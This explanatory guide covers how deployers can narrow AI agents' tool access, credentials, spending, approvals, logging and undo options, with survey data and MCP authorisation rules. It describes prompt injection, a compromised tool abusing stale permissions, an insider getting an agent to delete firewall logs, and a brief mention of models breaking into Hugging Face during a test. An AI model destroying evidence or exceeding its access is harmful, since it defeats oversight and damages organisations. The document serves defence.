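The deployer should first state the task specifically, because a description as broad as "help with office work" would justify almost any tool. A task such as "arrange the employee's meetings and tell the guests" justifies a calendar and a way to send messages. The deployer can then go through the inventory and check, for each tool, whether the agent could do the task without it. If a tool might be useful later, the deployer should add it only when the agent needs it, since adding it takes a minute.

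The deployer should also consider how the tools combine. Willison (2025) recommends a scheme by Tim Kellogg called MCP Colors, which labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted content and blue if it can take a critical action, meaning one that an attacker must not be able to trigger. An agent should not mix red and blue tools. This is a good defence against prompt injection, but applied strictly it would rule out any assistant that both reads and sends email, so many deployers will want to allow the mix when a person approves the critical action first.

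### Six choices for each tool

| Choice | A narrow setting | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Read only, or changes to one calendar or folder | Somebody else has to finish any job that goes outside it |
| Credentials | The agent's own account, with a key that expires when the job ends | Set-up work, and long jobs that stop when the key expires |
| Spending limit | A fixed sum per order and per month, which the shop or bank enforces | Larger orders wait for a person, even when they are legitimate |
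| Approval | A person confirms outside messages and irreversible actions | Delay, and the approver's attention |
| Record of use | A log of every call, stored where the agent cannot edit it | Storage, and one more copy of private data to protect |
| Means of undoing | Drafts, delayed sending, tested backups | Slower results, and the price of the backups |

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations often grant agents too many permissions at the design stage, for example by letting an email assistant write to any inbox. One simple remedy is to give the agent the same permissions as its user, as one team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did. This prevents the "confused deputy" problem, where somebody with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for them. But the user's permissions are only an upper limit, because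 the agent may not need all of them. A meeting assistant, for example, doesn't need to issue visitor passes just because the employee using it can.

The agent should have its own account, because if it uses the employee's login, no one can tell from the logs which of them took an action. The Directorate also recommends checking permissions at every request. In one of its scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling tool can then use account functions that should have required a new check.

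The Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge how risky its next step is.

Logs also need protection from the agent. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an update agent has broad permission to write files, and a malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys the evidence. The Directorate recommends keeping agents away from logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

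A means of undoing often costs the least in usefulness, because it takes nobody's attention until something goes wrong.

### An office assistant before and after

The office assistant in the inventory had a calendar, an email account, a browser and code execution. Suppose the firm now defines the assistant's task as arranging one employee's meetings, emailing the guests about them, and reordering office supplies. The assistant doesn't need code execution, the customer database or visitor passes for that task.

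| Access | Before | After | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read and change the employee's calendar | The same, with approval for events that have outside guests | Some meetings move an hour or two later |
| Reading email | The whole mailbox | A separate mailbox that receives only messages about meetings, through a forwarding rule | Requests that the rule misses |
| Sending email | To anyone, as the employee | From the assistant's own address, with approval for outsiders | Instant replies to outsiders |
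| Supplies | The shop's website, with a saved company card | An ordering tool for the usual products, up to $200 a month | Unusual or larger orders |
| Browser | The employee's normal profile | None | Looking up trains and restaurants |
| Code execution | A company machine with internet access and a database key | None | Help with spreadsheets |
| Notes | Kept until somebody deletes them | Expire after 90 days, and the employee can read and edit them | Older preferences |

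For sending email, the six choices might be as follows. The assistant may send only from its own address. Its key works only for that mailbox and expires every week. It has no money to spend and can send at most 30 messages a day, so a fault can't produce hundreds. A person approves messages to outsiders. The mail server copies every message to an archive that the assistant can't open. Each message waits ten minutes in the outbox, where the employee can cancel it.

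The firm should also cancel the old database key. Withdrawing code execution stops this assistant from reading the key, but any other program on the machine can still use it.

The inventory listed twelve pairs of a private source and a tool that could send its contents out. Four remain, because the assistant could still copy information from its mailbox or notes into an email or a calendar invitation. A person now reviews anything addressed to an outsider before it is sent. The ordering tool accepts only product codes and quantities, which leaves little room for private text. But a message to a colleague needs no approval, and the colleague's own assistant may read it and pass it on.

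If the supplier offers no ordering tool, the firm could set up a browser profile that loads only the supplier's site and a shop account with its own monthly limit. This setup takes more work to maintain than a narrow tool, and a small firm may find it simpler to have the employee place the orders.

### How many irreversible errors remain

A rough calculation helps to decide how much approval is worth. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, and a tenth of those errors are irreversible. The expected number of irreversible errors a month is

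$$1000 \times 0.005 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

If a person approves the actions and catches 80% of these errors, the firm would expect 0.1 irreversible errors a month, or one every ten months instead of one every two. That is still 1.2 a year, and if the errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which safeguards are worth the effort. At 20 seconds each, approving all 1,000 actions would take more than five and a half hours a month. Only 100 of the actions are irreversible, and approving just those would take 33 minutes and prevent the same number of irreversible errors. Delayed sending also helps, because people can cancel mistakes before they take effect. If errors are spread evenly across actions and people cancel half of the irreversible ones in time, 0.25 a month remain without any approvals and 0.05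 with them.

The calculation treats all irreversible errors as equal, although deleting a database is much worse than sending a stray email. It also assumes that one error doesn't lead to others. It can't be used to estimate the risk of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying and can word a request so that it looks routine to the approver.

### Approval fatigue

The 80% is the least certain number in the calculation, because people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. At a conference covered in TechTarget Japan's *頻繁な承認が生む“確認疲れ” 「MCP」を安全に使う権限管理とは* (2026), speakers warned that asking users to confirm every important operation leads to "confirmation fatigue", after which approval becomes a formality. This is practitioners' opinion, so it supports the claim that frequent requests make approval less careful, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

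The effect could reverse the benefit of asking more often. Suppose a person who sees 100 requests a month catches 80% of the irreversible errors, but one who sees 1,000 catches only 20%. Requiring approval for every action would then leave 0.4 irreversible errors a month, four times as many as requiring it only for irreversible actions.

A deployer can measure how often its approver catches mistakes by occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong request, such as an invitation to a test address with the wrong date, and counting the rejections. The approver can check a request that shows the recipient, the full text and the reason for sending, but not one that reads only "Allow `send_email`?"

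### How companies limit their agents

The best-known figures on practice come from Pan and colleagues, who surveyed 306 agent developers and analysed the answers of the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

The figure is weaker evidence of caution than it seems. In the interviews, teams attributed their step limits to the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and the need for speed, so safety was not the only reason. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample came largely from the researchers' own networks and events. The answers date from July to October 2025, and deployers may have raised their limits since, as agents can now work unaided for much longer.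 Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed rates.

The interviews are more useful for deciding which tools to grant, because they describe the limits teams put on their agents. Of 20 teams, 16 had the agent follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One team's agent investigated faults in live systems but could only write reports for engineers. Others let agents make changes in a sandbox and ran automatic checks before anything reached the live system. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration, and only inside a sandbox.

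*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of twelve companies, found a similar preference for work that people can check. At four of the companies, agents did narrow tasks such as code review and fault analysis, and people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further. Participants also feared losing track of their software as agents wrote code faster than people could review it. Limiting the number of steps an agent can take doesn't solve that problem if each step produces more than a person can read.

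### What a risk score can hide

Some organisations score an agent's risk before deciding how closely to control it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as its authority to act, how many systems it can reach and how reversible its actions are. An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Otherwise, it is medium risk if it scores 2 on any dimension and low risk if it scores 1 on all of them.

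Their typical tool-using agent scores 25 points, an average of 2.08 per dimension. It counts as high risk because it scores 3 on two dimensions: system reach, since it calls other companies' services, and data egress, since information can leave by several routes. The table compares it with two of their other examples and an invented agent whose only problem is that its actions can't be undone.

| Agent | Scores | Average | Highest score | Rating |
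|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | Two 3s, nine 2s, one 1 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Decision-support system | One 3, three 2s, eight 1s | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Knowledge assistant | Two 2s, ten 1s | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Invented agent with irreversible actions | One 3, eleven 1s | 1.17 | 3 | High |

The last two agents have the same average, though one answers questions from internal documents and the other could destroy something permanently. A deployer who looked only at averages would treat them alike, because averaging the one dimension that matters with eleven harmless ones obscures it. The decision-support system shows the same problem with regulated data, such as medical records.

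TrustX still calculates the average, supposedly to separate low from medium risk, but under its published rules the average never changes a rating. An average of 1.5 or more makes an agent medium risk, but no agent can reach 1.5 without scoring at least 2 somewhere, and a single 2 is already enough for a medium rating.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana anticipate the complaint that rating an agent high risk for a single 3 is too strict and could discourage valuable products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good argument for examining such an agent closely, but using the highest score also hides improvement. The office assistant would rate as high risk both before and after the firm narrowed its access, because it still exchanges email with outsiders.

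The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them, as the paper acknowledges. For authority to act, its rubric gives a 3 to systems with "full transaction execution authority" and a 1 to read-only or advisory systems, yet its example of an agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1. A 3 would move that agent from medium to high risk. A deployer can use the overall risk rating to decide how much scrutiny a grant needs, but should use the individual scores to decide what to change.

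### Limits in the services an agent reaches

Narrow limits achieve little if the agent also has a general-purpose tool. For example, an agent with a read-only tool for Google Drive can still edit the same files in a logged-in browser. This problem is serious for coding agents, because they can do very little of their job without a command line, which is a general-purpose tool.

The solution is to also set limits in the services themselves, so that they apply whichever route the agent takes. If the agent has its own Drive account with read-only permission, it can't edit the files through the dedicated tool, the browser or a program. A card's $200 limit applies on every website. A mistaken command can't delete the backups if none of the credentials the agent can reach allow it. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues put a layer between the agent and the team's live systems, so the agent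 could use only the operations that the layer offered.

This works only if the agent can't pick up a more powerful credential, so there must be no saved employee passwords in its browser and no forgotten keys on the machine where its code runs. A sandbox that can contact only a short list of addresses gives further protection, but it breaks jobs that need a new software package or website.

Deployers don't control other companies' services, some of which have faults, as the gym's booking system did. After that case, ASD advised organisations that provide online services to expect agents to find weaknesses quickly and at scale, to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to authenticate users properly. If a service offers only full access or none, the safest choice is often to have the agent prepare the action and a person carry it out.

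### MCP's authorisation rules

The Model Context Protocol has gradually made it easier to put limits in services. Its rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard in which an application receives a limited token for somebody's account instead of the password. Four revisions brought the main changes:

- The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 revision added the first authorisation framework, based on OAuth 2.1.
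- The June 2025 revision required applications to specify which server a token is for, which prevents a malicious server from obtaining access tokens.
- The November 2025 revision let a server ask for further permissions when a task needs them, so that users don't have to grant everything at the start.
- The July 2026 revision required applications to check who issued an authorisation response, whenever the response identifies its issuer, and to stop reusing credentials with a different issuer.

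The latest change matters because one agent application may connect to many servers, each with its own system for granting access. The protocol's maintainers explain in their release announcement that this makes "mix-up" attacks, in which an application confuses one issuer with another, more common. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth and that the revision mainly clarifies how they apply to agents. That is reassuring, since companies already have experience with them.

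The rules determine how a server grants access, but the deployer must still decide how much to grant. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol's specification, and servers on the user's own computer take their credentials from the environment, which is where the office assistant's forgotten database key was. Long tasks need particular care because an agent's access can grow as it works. Tabata explains that applications should keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more. Applications can also request refresh tokens, which renew access after a short-lived token expires, so the deployer may have to revoke the refresh token too to end the agent's access.

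An extension to the protocol that became stable in June 2026 lets a company's administrators approve servers centrally. An employee logs in once, and every approved server connects automatically. This reduces fatigue from repeated consent prompts, which the protocol's maintainers describe as one of the biggest problems for companies, and gives the company one record of who can reach which servers. But access depends on the employee's groups and roles, not on the task, so an assistant that only arranges meetings could start with every server the employee may use unless somebody narrows the list.

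The maintainers have postponed the next version from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, so a deployer choosing tools now should base its plans on the July rules.

### Official guidance in late 2026

The United States has concentrated on preparing standards. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials running the AI Agent Standards Initiative invited finance, healthcare and education organisations to describe the obstacles they face in deploying agents, and planned to use the answers in future standards work and possible guidance. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, but the paper proposes a project and doesn't tell firms which access to grant.

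The Australian Signals Directorate gives more specific advice, which is not legally binding. In May 2026 it told organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Directorate (2026) added that organisations should widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. In August it also advised individuals against giving agents broad access.

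Many deployed agents don't seem to follow the advice to limit them to non-sensitive tasks. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% retrieved confidential data. Taken literally, the advice would also stop the office assistant from reading any mail that contains private information, and it could hardly arrange meetings without that mail. A firm can reasonably treat the advice as its default and make exceptions for individual tools. The Directorate also recommends deciding who owns the risk, so each exception should have a named person who accepted it and a review date.
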